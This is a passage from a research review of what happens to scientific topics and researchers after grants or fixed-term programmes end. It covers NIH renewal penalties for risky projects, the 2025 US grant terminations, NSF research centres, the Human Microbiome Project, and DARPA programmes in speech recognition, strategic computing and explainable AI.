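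In the defence technologies most exposed to the cuts, patents that drew on science increased at first and then declined over the long run. Babina and colleagues followed patents for only five years after each cut, so they could have seen the increase but missed the later decline. Scientists who lose public money may first commercialise what they already know and later run short of new ideas.

### Which projects get renewed

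Laboratories can also lose a topic when a project's grant is not renewed. A researcher who moved to a new subject for a targeted grant will often need another grant to stay there. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied 103,164 periods of R01 funding between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk in four ways, using only publications that credited the grant, and compared the riskiest tenth of projects with the least risky tenth.

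| Measure of risk | What it captures | Difference in renewal rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between the most and least cited papers | −9.5 |
| Disruption | Later papers cite the work but ignore its sources | −11.1 |
| Pivoting | New combinations of subjects compared with the researcher's previous five years | −6.9 |
| Standing out | Combinations of subjects that nobody else funded in the same area uses | −4.0 |

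The pivoting result, a relative fall of 15.2%, implies renewal rates of about 45% for the projects closest to researchers' earlier work and 38% for those furthest from it. If the same rates applied at a second renewal, about 21 of every 100 of the closest projects would survive both, compared with 15 of the furthest. This probably overstates the long-run difference, because a researcher who has worked on a subject for five years is no longer new to it.

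When Azoulay and Greenblatt separated novelty from risk, they found that novel research had higher renewal rates, so reviewers don't seem to object to new subjects as such. But the renewal penalty for risk was larger in more novel areas and for less experienced investigators. A programme that uses young researchers to open up a neglected subject would have both disadvantages.

The study used public data that show whether a grant continued but do not include applications, so some of the projects without renewal may belong to researchers who never applied for it. If a researcher took a grant on an unfamiliar topic and planned to return to their old one, their project would be counted as failing to continue, although no reviewer had rejected it. The difference in renewal rates therefore reflects both reviewers' decisions and researchers' choices about whether to apply.

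It is also uncertain how well the figures apply to targeted grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt left out awards reviewed by special panels, which may not be renewable, and RFAs usually have their own panels. Grants from a one-time call may do worse than the study suggests, because they compete for renewal against open proposals before reviewers who had no part in choosing the topic.

### Fewer PhDs on the topic

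A cut can also reduce the number of students who train on a topic. In preliminary slides titled *How DOEs Government Funding Fuel Scientists?*, Dugoua, Gerarden and colleagues (2025) use PhD dissertations from 191 American institutions to estimate how the US Department of Energy's research budget affects the number written on each energy technology, from solar power to coal.

A promising technology attracts both money and students, so simply comparing budgets with dissertations would be misleading. Dugoua and colleagues therefore use the difference between what the department requested for a technology and what Congress gave it. In 2011, for example, Congress funded a programme on unconventional fossil fuels that the department had not proposed. Some of these differences can be predicted from which party is in power or from the technology involved. The researchers remove the predictable part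 and treat the rest as close to random, assuming that the department knows at least as much as Congress about which technologies are promising.

The estimated elasticity is about 0.2 to 0.4, so a 10% increase in funding produces roughly 2 to 4% more dissertations. Funding here means a stock that adds up the current year's budget and earlier ones, with older money counting for less:

stock = this year's budget + (1 − δ) × last year's budget + (1 − δ)² × the budget before that + …

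The discount rate δ determines how quickly a cut takes effect. Suppose Congress permanently halves a budget that has been steady for many years. If δ is 50%, the stock falls by 25% in the first year and eventually by 50%. With an elasticity of 0.3, dissertations fall by 8% in the first year and by 19% in the long run. If δ is 10%, the stock falls by only 5% in the first year, and dissertations by less than 2%. A funder that checks soon after a cut could easily conclude that students had not reacted.

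At these elasticities, each additional dissertation costs $3 million to $6 million, although the money also pays for other research. The same elasticities imply that a topic that loses half its funding would keep about four-fifths of its new PhDs. Students and supervisors can often use other money, and some departments keep posts and equipment after a budget ends.

These figures could change before the study is final, and the slides include a request for feedback on whether the method is convincing. The study identifies energy dissertations by searching for words in titles and abstracts. A student who would have written about materials anyway might mention batteries when battery funding is plentiful, and would then be counted as a new energy scientist. The estimates also combine increases and decreases in funding. If professors keep working on a topic after learning it, cuts could reduce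 the number of dissertations by less than increases raise it, and a single elasticity would not show the difference.

### Small grants after the Soviet collapse

The evidence so far comes from a country where a scientist who lost one grant could apply for another. When the Soviet Union ended in 1991, scientists there lost most of their public funding at once. Some earned as little as $7 a month, and some went unpaid. By 1993 the number of researchers in Russian higher education had fallen by 35%, although the Academy of Sciences, which did most of the country's basic research, had lost only 6.5% of its researchers.

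That year the financier George Soros funded emergency grants of $500, roughly a scientist's yearly salary. To get the money out quickly, his foundation used a simple rule instead of the usual review. Basic scientists qualified if they had published at least three papers in suitable journals since 1988, had a low income and promised to spend most of 1993 on their research. In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) compared scientists who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed. The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cut-off and made them more likely to stay in science, with long-lasting effects.

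An earlier draft, Ganguli (2011), explains the comparison in detail. For example, if two physicists had each published two papers in 1992 and one several years before, the one whose older paper came out in 1988 qualified, while the one whose older paper came out in 1987 did not. About half of the scientists just below the cut-off were still publishing between 1998 and 2002, and receiving a grant raised that share by an estimated 40 percentage points.

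Such a large effect from a year's pay deserves some caution. Many eligible scientists never applied, so crossing the cut-off raised the chance of receiving a grant by only about 15 percentage points. To estimate the effect on each recipient, the method scales up the jump in staying in science at the cut-off from roughly 6 points to 40, and any error grows in the same proportion. Scientists also counted as staying if they published at least one paper in five years, a lenient test that does not show whether they kept their topics or worked on them full-time.

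The grants had a large effect on whether people stayed in science in the former Soviet Union, except in Moscow, where they had no effect and other jobs and foreign money were easier to find. This difference makes the result more believable, and it fits American evidence that a single NIH grant adds little to a scientist's output when other funding is available. Small grants can preserve a field cheaply if the recipients would otherwise have nothing, but in a richer system the same money may go mainly to people who would have stayed anyway.

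The foundation also gave $1,000 to the teams of about 2,000 leading scientists. These leaders were no more likely to stay in science than similar scientists without the team grant, probably because both groups already had strong reasons to stay. Ganguli also studied 456 junior co-authors who were likely to have been members of such teams. Those whose leader had a grant were 12 percentage points more likely to be publishing in the first four years, but the difference had disappeared by 1998–2002. This is weaker evidence than the main result because she could not identify the team members directly. It suggests that one payment can delay junior researchers' departure from science but not prevent it.

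### The American terminations of 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, US agencies including the NSF began to enforce lists of unwanted words in research documents and grant applications, according to *Science Under Threat* (2026), a paper on how the lists affected economists' choice of topics. The words included "diversity", "equity" and "climate change". The NSF had cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants by January 2026. The magazine Bay Nature reports that more than 1,500 NSF grants, about one in 20, lost funding between April and July 2025, and that over 1,400 of these contained words related to diversity, equity and inclusion.

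These figures count decisions about grants and don't show how many projects stopped. Some researchers continued with other money, and courts ordered the government to restore many grants. A laboratory whose grant was restored may still have lost its team. If a one-month funding gap is enough to make postdocs leave an R01 laboratory, a gap of several months with no promise of renewal probably does at least as much damage.

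Bay Nature describes a five-year, $2.8 million NIH grant to San Francisco State University for a study of how walks among redwoods affected young people's stress hormones and cell repair. The NIH cancelled the grant in March 2025, a week before the participants were due to hear the first results. The university laid off a staff member, and one of the lead researchers offered to keep working on the publications as a volunteer. After a lawsuit restored some of the money, the team rehired the staff member, but it did fewer analyses than planned and took no more groups to the woods.

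The Lawrence Hall of Science, a science centre at Berkeley, lost nine grants worth more than $6 million. Its managers turned federally funded workshops into an online training business, whose first workshop drew four people. They also opened an exhibition on the culture of the Ohlone people, although the exhibition's grant had been cancelled, restored and cancelled again. Federal money was only about a fifth of the centre's budget, so it could survive while it looked for another source of income. Researchers who depended entirely on federal grants had less time to adapt. Those who gave up are also less likely to appear in a magazine article about how people coped.

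New funding was also harder to get. The think tank ITIF reports in *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025) that the NIH awarded 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. R01 awards fell by 24%. Scott Delaney, a former Harvard researcher who started the Grant Witness project to track the terminations, told Bay Nature that the NIH and private foundations were getting more applications while giving out less.

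In *Before the Exodus?* (2026), Azoulay, Sadun and Scur surveyed 916 PhD students and postdocs in biomedicine shortly after the changes began. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, down 22 percentage points from how they had felt six months earlier. The share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. Fewer people tend to leave than say they will, especially in the first months of a crisis, and those angry about the changes may have been more willing to answer. Still, PhD students and postdocs were also the group that left in the greatest numbers after R01 interruptions.

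### How a cancelled topic differs from a finished programme

A researcher in a fixed-term programme knows when the money will end. PIs told Tham and colleagues that they try to time hiring so that students and postdocs can leave naturally around the end of a grant. Researchers can also finish experiments, deposit data and apply for successor funding while they still have results to show. A researcher whose grant is cancelled loses this time to prepare. Cancellation can also waste money already spent if a study has collected its samples but can no longer pay anyone to analyse them.

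Political cancellation also affects later applications, because an agency that has cancelled grants over their subject is likely to reject new proposals on that subject for the same reason. When a programme ends on schedule, researchers can still seek open funding for its topic, and a good record may help. Political cancellation therefore makes a topic less valuable to its researchers, and some will leave who would otherwise have stayed because switching topics is difficult.

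Some researchers may instead wait for a change of government. Waiting is easiest for people with permanent posts, and it keeps their expertise available. Charlotte Tate, who co-led the redwood study, warned that waiting would work only if the agencies could rebuild afterwards. The military cuts of the 1970s are a discouraging precedent because that funding never fully returned.

Cancellation also makes persistence harder to measure. A researcher who avoids a banned word may describe the same work in other terms, which would lower a similarity score based on titles and abstracts even if the topic had not changed. Citations would be a better guide in such cases.

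Sudden cancellations are an imperfect natural experiment. Researchers did not choose when their money would stop, but the government's hostility to a subject may also discourage students, universities and private funders, so a later fall in research on it would not be due only to the lost grants. One could partly separate these effects by comparing cancelled projects on the same subject that had a few months of funding left with those that had several years left. Both groups would face the same hostility, but the second would have lost much more money.

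## Research centres and initiatives with a fixed end date

A planned end date gives universities and researchers time to decide what to keep. Several studies have followed fixed-term centres past the end of their funding, but most examine whether the centre survived rather than whether anyone still works on its original topic.

### The Engineering Research Centers after NSF funding

The NSF has funded Engineering Research Centers (ERCs) since 1985. Each brings university departments and companies together to develop one kind of technology, such as power electronics or engineered tissue. According to the ERC Association's *ERC Overview Fact Sheet* (2024), a centre receives NSF money for up to ten years, starting at $3.5 million a year and rising to at most $6 million. The NSF then calls the centre "graduated" and expects it to support itself.

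Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, found that 27 (82%) of the 33 centres that had graduated by January 2010 were still operating. Of these, 23 still had the main features of an ERC, such as combining research and teaching with work for industry and involving students in interdisciplinary research. By August 2024, 54 centres had graduated, and about 78% were still supporting themselves as ERC-like centres, according to the ERC Association's *Status of ERCs by Year*.

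Most of the centres that survived to 2010 had become much smaller. More than 70% had less money than before, and the median budget was about $2 million a year. The mean was higher, at about $6 million, because a few centres had grown, one of them to $50 million.

The typical surviving centre seems to have lost more than its NSF funding. In 2009, 21 centres with NSF funding received $160.1 million from all sources, an average of $7.6 million each, and the NSF provided 41% of it. A centre that lost only the NSF's share would still have about $4.5 million, more than twice the median for graduated centres. This is a rough comparison of a mean with a median, and of newer centres with older ones, but the directors' accounts support the conclusion. Companies had joined partly because the NSF was paying for much of the research. When it stopped, some asked why it would abandon good work, and their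 representatives found the membership fees harder to justify.

NSF money had also paid for things that few other funders would support, including long-term basic research, technicians, shared equipment and undergraduates' laboratory work. After the funding ended, 60% of the centres abolished the post of education director, and many cut their work with schools. Most reported doing more short-term, applied projects as they came to rely on companies. Only a few reported doing less basic research across disciplines, which is surprising given how much the centres had shrunk.

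Many surviving centres had also changed what they worked on. Directors at 72% of the survivors reported changes in their field or in the industry they served, and more than 80% had started new research programmes in response. These answers don't show how many centres left their original topic. A data storage centre that adopts a new method of magnetic recording is still working on data storage, but a centre that moves into a neighbouring field because more funding is available there may have left its topic.

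### Which centres survived

The reasons for closing included a general lack of money, pressure from universities to have fewer centres and a broken promise about royalties. Semiconductor companies had also cut their support for university research on silicon.

All the centres that had closed by 2010 came from the first four groups that the NSF funded. Many early centres had spent their last years applying for a second ERC award. Nine centres applied in all, but three succeeded, and only one of those completed a second full term. Later centres started looking for other money sooner, and the NSF began to require a business plan in the sixth year. These changes may have helped them survive, but the early centres had also had more time to close. By 2024, the number of graduated centres that no longer operated as self-supporting ERCs had roughly doubled to 12, which suggests that time was at least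 part of the explanation.

Williams and Lewis also compared the ten centres that seemed most successful with the eight that had struggled most. Eight of the ten had planned to continue as an ERC and build on their existing strengths, compared with three of the eight. The struggling centres had more often planned to become something else, and had made large changes to their mission and staff.

This is weak evidence that centres should stay with their original subject. With so few centres, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in seven if the plan had no effect. A centre whose subject was still attracting money also had less reason to change it, so good prospects may have led to the plan rather than the other way round.

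Williams and Lewis believe that good leadership, a committed university and a core group of interested professors also helped. Of the surviving centres, 96% had involved their faculty in planning for the end of NSF funding. But Williams and Lewis had little information on the less successful centres, which may have planned in the same way.

A centre's survival can depend heavily on its director. When one centre's NSF funding ended, its director resigned and closed it. The companies on its advisory board then asked the university to find a new director and reopen the centre, which was doing well by the time of the survey.

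Three-quarters of the centres thought the NSF had been too optimistic about their ability to support themselves, but 60% thought ten years was long enough to establish a centre. They objected mainly to how suddenly the money stopped, although the NSF reduces its payments over the last two years. Some centres had made the drop in funding more gradual by saving companies' membership fees from earlier years, much as Freeman and Van Reenen suggested universities do with part of their NIH grants.

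### Centres that depend on company fees

The NSF also supports smaller centres through its Industry/University Cooperative Research Centers programme. Companies usually pay $30,000 to $50,000 a year to join a centre, help choose its projects and share the results. Each centre needs at least six members and $300,000 a year in fees. Around 2011, the NSF paid participating universities an average of about $75,000 a year each, for up to ten years.

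*Predictors of Cooperative Research Center Post-Graduation Survival and Success* (McGowen, 2010) followed up all 70 centres whose NSF funding had ended. *Research Center Sustainability and Survival* (Gray, Tornatzky and colleagues, 2012) reports that more than three-quarters were still open a year after the funding ended. About two-thirds were open at the time of the study, some of them more than 20 years after losing NSF support. Most closures therefore seem to have happened before the funding ended or soon afterwards.

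The surviving centres had about as many projects, members and students as centres NSF still funded, and similar incomes. They probably did better than the ERCs because they lost only a small grant and already had paying members, whereas an ERC has to replace several million dollars a year when its core funding ends.

Three things predicted which centres survived: whether they had completed their first NSF award, how large their budget was in the year NSF funding ended, and how much US companies spent on research that year. Together these explained about half of the variation. Centres can't control how much companies spend on research, and a funder that sets an end date ten years ahead can't know whether that date will fall in a recession.

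Gray and colleagues also studied four centres that failed. The centres' problems included having no doctoral students, losing university support and having nobody ready to replace a departing leader, and one problem often led to another. Several successful centres had changed how they worked. A polymer centre at the University of Massachusetts was losing members as its NSF funding ran out, so it split into small groups of companies with similar interests, and eventually prospered. But a steel research centre at the Colorado School of Mines kept the original model and grew despite a major restructuring of the American steel industry.

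### Problems with survival rates

A topic can outlast the centre that worked on it. Ohio State University's Center for Welding Research became the Edison Welding Institute, which is no longer directly part of the university and does about $25 million of research a year. A count of centres still open at their universities would leave it out. Similarly, Williams and Lewis do not include MIT's bioprocess engineering centre among their 27 surviving centres, but it merged into a second ERC on almost the same subject, which was still open.

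Two of the 27 surviving ERCs were centres in little more than name, with only one or two professors left, but each counts as much towards the 82% as the centre with $50 million a year. In ATE Central's *Epilogue Project Finds ATE Centers’ Ideas Persist*, Gerhard Salinger, a former official of the NSF's programme for training technicians, defines sustainability as the survival of a centre's ideas rather than its buildings and staff. That definition is closer to what a funder of research usually wants, but surviving ideas are much harder to count than surviving centres.

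The survival rate also depends on which centres a study includes. By 2010 the NSF had funded 54 ERCs, of which 33 had graduated and 15 were still receiving money. The other six had presumably lost their funding early. If they all closed, 27 of 39 centres survived, or 69%, compared with 82% of the graduated centres alone. The same calculation for 2024 adds seven centres and also gives 69%. The lower figure is more useful to a funder estimating how many of the centres it starts will last.

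Closed centres are also less likely to answer questions. In 2005, NSF staff contacted 16 graduated ERCs. Eight replied, and all eight were still open. One of the others had closed, so with seven unknown, the true survival rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 94%. Williams and Lewis established whether each of their 33 centres was open, but only 26 answered their first questionnaire. The directors of some closed centres did reply, and leaving them out makes the end of NSF funding look less damaging:

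| Change since NSF funding ended | All responding centres | Surviving centres only |
|---|---|---|
| Less money | More than 80% | More than 70% |
| Fewer faculty | 62% | 47% |
| Fewer graduate students | 57% | 40% |
| Fewer undergraduates | 70% | 57% |

None of these studies compares the centres with similar groups that never had NSF funding, such as teams that narrowly lost an ERC competition, so they can't show how much the programme contributed to survival. High survival rates are also common in public health programmes. Gray and colleagues cite a review by Scheirer (2005) in which 14 of 17 studies found that at least 60% of sites continued in some form after their first funding ended, although fewer continued to benefit the people they were meant to serve.

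The NSF division that runs the ERC programme commissioned Williams and Lewis's survey, and nearly all the answers came from the centres' current directors. Directors have good reason to describe their centres as successful, especially if they still apply for federal grants. They criticised the NSF, which suggests that they were not simply trying to please it, but they may still have overstated their own centres' success.

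### How other funders took up the human microbiome

The Human Microbiome Project is better evidence on whether a topic can outlast a programme, because NIH staff counted funding and researchers across the whole subject. The NIH spent $215 million on the project between fiscal 2007 and 2016. Proctor, LoTempio and colleagues (2019), in *A review of 10 years of human microbiome research activities*, found that the NIH spent another $880 million on microbiome research outside the project over the same period. Before the project began, five NIH institutes together had spent only about $5 million a year on the topic.

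The other funding overtook the project's in 2011 and reached about $100 million a year by 2012. From 2012 to 2016, the project provided $63 million, or 8%, of the $791 million that the NIH spent on microbiome research. When the project ended, microbiome research therefore lost a much smaller share of its funding than an ERC loses when its NSF money stops.

Most microbiome researchers had also never been part of the project, which supported 65 investigators. The number of principal investigators with microbiome grants outside the project rose from 157 in 2012 to 391 in 2016, and the number of institutes funding them rose from 15 to 21. Some of the 65 may have returned to their old subjects without much effect on the field.

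The funding that followed was mainly open. Grants to individual researchers made up 88% of the money outside the project from 2012 to 2016, and most awards came through general NIH announcements that let applicants propose their own topics. The NIH's total budget was flat or falling for much of this period, so microbiome researchers won money that could have gone to other subjects.

The project's design probably helped. Its researchers developed methods for sampling microbes from the body, catalogued microbial genomes and publicly released data and software. This made the topic easier to enter. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, ease of entry is one of the conditions under which temporary funding can have a lasting effect. A centre that keeps most of its equipment and expertise in one building does less to help outsiders enter a topic.

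But the field might have grown quickly even without the project. DNA sequencing was becoming cheaper, and earlier studies had already linked gut microbes to obesity. Some researchers may also have added microbiome measurements to existing projects because the subject was fashionable. Proctor and colleagues guarded against this by counting only the part of each grant that paid for microbiome research. That part averaged 68% of the budget, so the microbiome was usually central to the work.

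The data stop in the project's last year. In August 2017, when NIH held a workshop on the human microbiome, 21 institutes and centres were still funding the topic (Huttenhower, Buck and colleagues, 2019, *2017 NIH-wide workshop report on “The Human Microbiome”*). This is good evidence that other funders had taken over by the time the project ended, but it doesn't show how long they kept funding it.

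Microbiome researchers could apply to many institutes, each interested in different diseases, so they did not depend on any one of them. University researchers working on silicon had fewer alternative funders when semiconductor companies reduced their support, and this contributed to the closure of at least one ERC. Another ERC that relied on a single industry survived after mergers between companies eliminated 80% of its potential sponsors.

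A funder can check for successor funding well before its programme ends by tracking its own share of total spending on the topic. In microbiome research, this share had fallen below half by 2011, five years before the programme ended. If the funder still pays for most of the work in the programme's last year, researchers will probably find it much harder to continue.

### Centres of excellence in Norway and Switzerland

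Norway's Centres of Excellence receive funding for ten years. The Research Council of Norway chooses them for scientific quality, not to fill a gap in a particular subject, so they show more about what happens to people and organisations than about what happens to targeted topics. The council's *Evaluation of the Norwegian Centres of Excellence (SFF) Funding Scheme* (2020), written by an international committee, covers 44 centres, of which 21 had ended by 2017. It calls the scheme a great success, mainly because of the centres' research, training and international collaboration, but acknowledges that it is hard to show how much of this the scheme caused. It also reports requests for a better exit strategy and recommends considering one.

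As with the American programmes, the names of centres in this scheme are a poor guide to whether research continued. May-Britt and Edvard Moser won a Nobel Prize in 2014 for a discovery they made in 2005 at their first Centre of Excellence. After that centre's funding ended, they led another centre under the same scheme. Successor funding can therefore come from the original funder, and a list of closed centres would not show that the work continued.

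*Bibliometric analysis and career mapping of the SFF scheme* (Sivertsen, Solberg and colleagues, 2019) used Norwegian records to follow the careers of people who had worked at the centres. By 2017, 90% of the PhD students from the first group of centres had completed their degrees. But people with PhDs from the centres seemed less likely to get permanent university posts than others with Norwegian PhDs, and many researchers stayed in temporary posts long after leaving a centre.

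Sivertsen and colleagues suggest that the centres may have caused part of this problem by attracting many talented people to the same fields, where they competed for a few permanent jobs. The NIH doubling had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Ambitious researchers may also have contributed by choosing to wait in temporary posts for the right job. Sivertsen and colleagues tracked people's jobs, not their topics, so some of those who left universities may have continued the same work elsewhere. Of the 720 people they followed outside the main Norwegian research system, more than 200 worked for companies.

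Switzerland tries to prevent this problem by making universities plan for permanent jobs. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) funds National Centres of Competence in Research (NCCRs), which must develop "structural measures", as the SNSF's *NCCR structural measures* calls them. These are mainly new professorships, but also include posts for junior group leaders, permanent management jobs and shared facilities. While a centre still has money to offer, universities therefore have to consider what they will keep after its funding ends.

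Funding for five centres in the humanities and social sciences ended in 2017, after 12 years. The SNSF's *Productive humanities and social sciences networks* (2017) credits them with creating professorships and institutes, and predicts a long-lasting impact. A funder's announcement in the year a programme closes is weak evidence of what happens later, but new professorships are a more believable sign that research will continue than a promise to look for grants. A professor appointed at 40 may teach and supervise students for 25 years. However, universities usually let professors choose their research topics, so someone with a permanent post may still move away from the centre's subject.

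## DARPA programmes in computing and AI after their funding ended

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. It has no laboratories of its own, and its programme managers leave after a few years, so it relies on the armed forces, companies or other funders to take over projects that work.

### How a DARPA programme works

Each programme depends heavily on its programme manager, usually a scientist or engineer who joins from industry or a university for three to five years. The manager chooses a problem, decides which groups to fund and can stop projects that fall behind. In *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development*, Fuchs used more than fifty interviews to study how managers made these decisions in semiconductor research between 1992 and 2008.

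In the 1990s, Jason Woo of UCLA showed a DARPA manager a graph of how an electrical property of silicon-germanium changed with its composition. The graph had only two data points. The manager told him that "two dots don't make a program", Woo faxed a third the next day, and the manager sent him a small grant. The same manager gave about $2 million to a group at IBM that was exploring the same idea. DARPA also required the researchers it funded to present their results to each other at workshops, so people at rival institutions learned about each other's work early.

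DARPA funding can make it easier for researchers to get later funding from other sources. One professor told Fuchs that after a DARPA grant, researchers have a paper or two published and can apply to the NSF, whose money "usually comes in a second wave". The manager of the silicon-germanium work said the tipping point came when IBM started investing its own money. Managers from this period stressed that DARPA was not the "sustaining piece" for a new technology.

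DARPA can also end a project early. In 1975 its director, George Heilmeier, began requiring proposals to answer six questions, including what the milestones would be. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, tied funding to reviews, typically every six to nine months, at which DARPA decided whether to continue. One of his programmes, on optical communication inside computer chips, gave teams nine months to make working devices and two more years to design networks with them. The third and last phase of a programme usually covered the hand-over, and a manager told Fuchs that Tether paid extra attention to the plans for it.

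Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by nearly half, although the agency's total funding stayed constant. An academic group whose programme ended in those years was therefore less likely to move to another DARPA programme on the same subject.

DARPA programmes often outlast their managers, so a research group can lose its main supporter before its funding ends. In *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, Richardson (2001) reports that companies complained that a new manager was more interested in starting a new programme than in helping to hand over an inherited one. He recommends matching managers' terms to the expected length of their projects. He also suggests that DARPA should sometimes keep promoting a promising technology after its programme ends, because the agency has few ways to do this once the manager has left.

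### How often another organisation takes over

Richardson's DARPA-funded study followed 18 programmes that began in fiscal 1991. He chose them without regard to whether they had succeeded, which is rare in research on DARPA. Twelve (67%) led to something the military used or adopted in a major development project. With so few programmes, the 95% interval is wide, from about 41% to 87%. Based on industry figures, the expected success rate for projects at a similar stage was only 18 to 25%.

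Nine of the 18 programmes had features that made a hand-over more likely. Some aimed from the start to put a technology into military equipment, and others were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of these nine succeeded, compared with five of the other nine. Companies that spend their own money on a project have a reason to continue it, and they probably also choose safer projects.

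Richardson also found that his team's earlier list of DARPA's achievements omitted about half of the successes from 1991. Industry often did the later development, and DARPA's part in it went unrecorded. The agency's own records were also poor. A quick search for what happened after a programme is therefore likely to miss a lot of continued work.

Some technologies failed to find a user even though the research was good. One programme worked on using diamond to conduct heat away from electronics, and cut the material's price from $1,000 a carat to less than $1. But the armed forces would have had to redesign existing equipment to use it, and they decided the benefit wasn't worth the cost. Richardson thought the United States had lost the market by 2001. A laser-guidance device from the 1970s did find another use. The Army dropped the guided rocket DARPA had developed it for, but at about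 the same time wanted a more accurate artillery shell. Engineers strengthened the device to survive being fired from a gun, and it went into the Copperhead shell.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later tried to assess DARPA's hand-overs on a larger scale. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) reports some successful hand-overs since 2010, but gives no overall success rate because DARPA defined and assessed hand-overs inconsistently. Defense One's *GAO* (2015) notes that the auditors examined ten of the 150 programmes that DARPA successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. Assessing all 150 would still have left out the programmes that DARPA abandoned.

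These figures are all about technologies, so they are only indirect evidence of what researchers did next. An engineer can change subject soon after handing a device to the Navy, or work for decades on a problem that the military has lost interest in. The histories of three programmes in computing and AI contain more information about the researchers themselves.

### Speech Understanding Research, 1971–1976

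In 1971 DARPA began a five-year programme, costing about $15 million, to build a computer system that could understand connected speech. The system had to handle a vocabulary of 1,000 words and misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences. The teams building systems came from Carnegie Mellon University, the Stanford Research Institute, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and two companies, Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) and System Development Corporation. After a review partway through, DARPA kept three system-building efforts.

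Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target in 1976, with a vocabulary of 1,011 words and an error rate of about 5%. But it could recognise only sentences that fitted a narrow, fixed grammar, and there was disagreement about how much progress this was towards understanding ordinary speech. DARPA ended the programme on schedule and did not fund the follow-up that researchers had hoped for.

Some of the researchers kept studying speech after the programme ended, including Raj Reddy, who had led the work at Carnegie Mellon and remained there. James and Janet Baker had already left the university for IBM, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems, which became known for its dictation software. DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s and again funded Carnegie Mellon and BBN. Reddy's student Kai-Fu Lee then built Sphinx, which could recognise continuous speech from people whose voices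 it had not been trained on.

A study that ended five years after the programme would have missed DARPA's return to speech recognition. It might also have recorded the Bakers as leaving academic research, although they had taken the topic into industry. They could continue the work without DARPA because IBM had started its own speech group in the early 1970s, which makes it hard to say how much of the later progress depended on the original programme. Speech recognition also had obvious value to computer companies, and a topic with no commercial use might not have survived an eight-year funding gap.

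### The Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993

DARPA's return to speech was part of a much larger programme. According to the publisher's summary of *Strategic computing*, a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, the agency spent an extra $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on research towards "machines that think". This was more than 60 times the cost of the speech programme, before adjusting for inflation. The money paid for work on chips, computer design and AI software, because DARPA wanted to advance the whole field at once.

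The programme also included projects meant to win the support of the armed forces. Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology*, a review of the history, lists an assistant for Air Force pilots, battle management software for the Navy and robotic vehicles for the Army. If these had worked well enough, each service would have had a reason to pay for further development.

Robert Kahn, the DARPA official who conceived the programme, also wanted to support people he already knew. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) calls it "a source of patronage for his professional family". Many of them had worked on computing before the programme, so their later careers are weak evidence that the money had a lasting effect.

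DARPA was changing how it chose researchers at the time. The Good Science Project, drawing on Roland and Shiman, describes how managers in the 1960s and 1970s often approached researchers directly and asked for proposals. New rules then required a public notice for any procurement above $10,000 and a thirty-day wait before negotiations. Under the old system, a manager could more easily move a trusted group from one programme to the next. Open competition gave newcomers a better chance, but probably made continued funding less certain for established groups.

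Strategic Computing ended gradually. Kahn left DARPA in 1985, and Jacob Schwartz, who took over its computing office in 1987, cut spending on AI because he doubted the field was ready for such large investments. DARPA's interest moved towards powerful parallel computers, which divide a task among many processors, and this work became part of a wider federal programme in the early 1990s. *ARPA and SCI*, another review of Roland and Shiman's book, describes the results as mixed and suggests that many of the goals were premature.

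The programme's topics fared very differently after the funding ended. Carnegie Mellon researchers who had worked on robotic vehicles kept developing them with other public money. In 1995 two members of the university's vehicle group crossed the United States in a car that did most of its own steering, and in 2007 a Carnegie Mellon team won DARPA's race for driverless cars in a mock city. Thinking Machines, the best-known company in parallel computing, had relied heavily on DARPA's support and filed for bankruptcy in 1994, but parallel computing went on to become standard.

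After a DARPA programme ended, the agency often funded the same topic again. Speech researchers received money from one programme and later from another, and DARPA also funded work on driverless vehicles more than once. A test of whether researchers stay with a topic without DARPA's support would therefore have to trace all their grants, including those from programmes with different names.

### Explainable AI, 2017–2021

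By the mid-2010s, neural networks could classify images and make predictions very well, but users often could not tell why a network gave a particular answer. DARPA drew up its Explainable AI programme in 2015 to address this. The programme funded teams from universities and companies. According to XAITK, the website of a software toolkit from the programme, research ran from 2017 to 2021.

In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha report that most teams built AI systems that could explain their decisions, with interfaces for presenting the explanations. Another team studied the psychology of explanation. The programme tested the results on two kinds of problem: helping analysts make sense of data and helping people supervise autonomous systems.

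One team came from the company Charles River Analytics, the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Brown University. In the programme's last year, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) looked back on the work in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They reported that many AI agents that seemed to perform well were too brittle to explain usefully, and that people formed badly mistaken ideas of how the AI worked, which were hard to correct. They found explanations based on cause and effect promising, but it wasn't always clear how to present them.

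A researcher who finds that an agent is too brittle to explain may spend the next five years making agents more reliable. In a search for papers on explanation, that researcher would appear to have left the topic, even though the programme led them to the new problem.

Some participants had studied explanation long before DARPA's call. William Clancey, who contributed to the work on psychology, was already studying around 1980 how expert systems could explain their reasoning. He lists his work connected with the programme in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. His case, like those of Kahn's colleagues, is a poor test of whether DARPA can keep newcomers working on a topic.

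*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review written for the programme, shows how much earlier work there was, with a 27-page history of explanation in AI and a bibliography of about 60 pages. Many of the funded teams could therefore build on this work, which made the topic easier to take up and probably also easier to continue.

Some papers published after the programme ended report work that began during it. Robert Hoffman, Shane Mueller and Gary Klein of the psychology team published a journal article on measures for judging AI explanations in 2023, but they had released an earlier version in 2018. Nobody seems to have published a count of the programme's teams that took up new work on explanation after 2021, or a record of who paid for it.

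### Whether DARPA caused the growth of explainable AI

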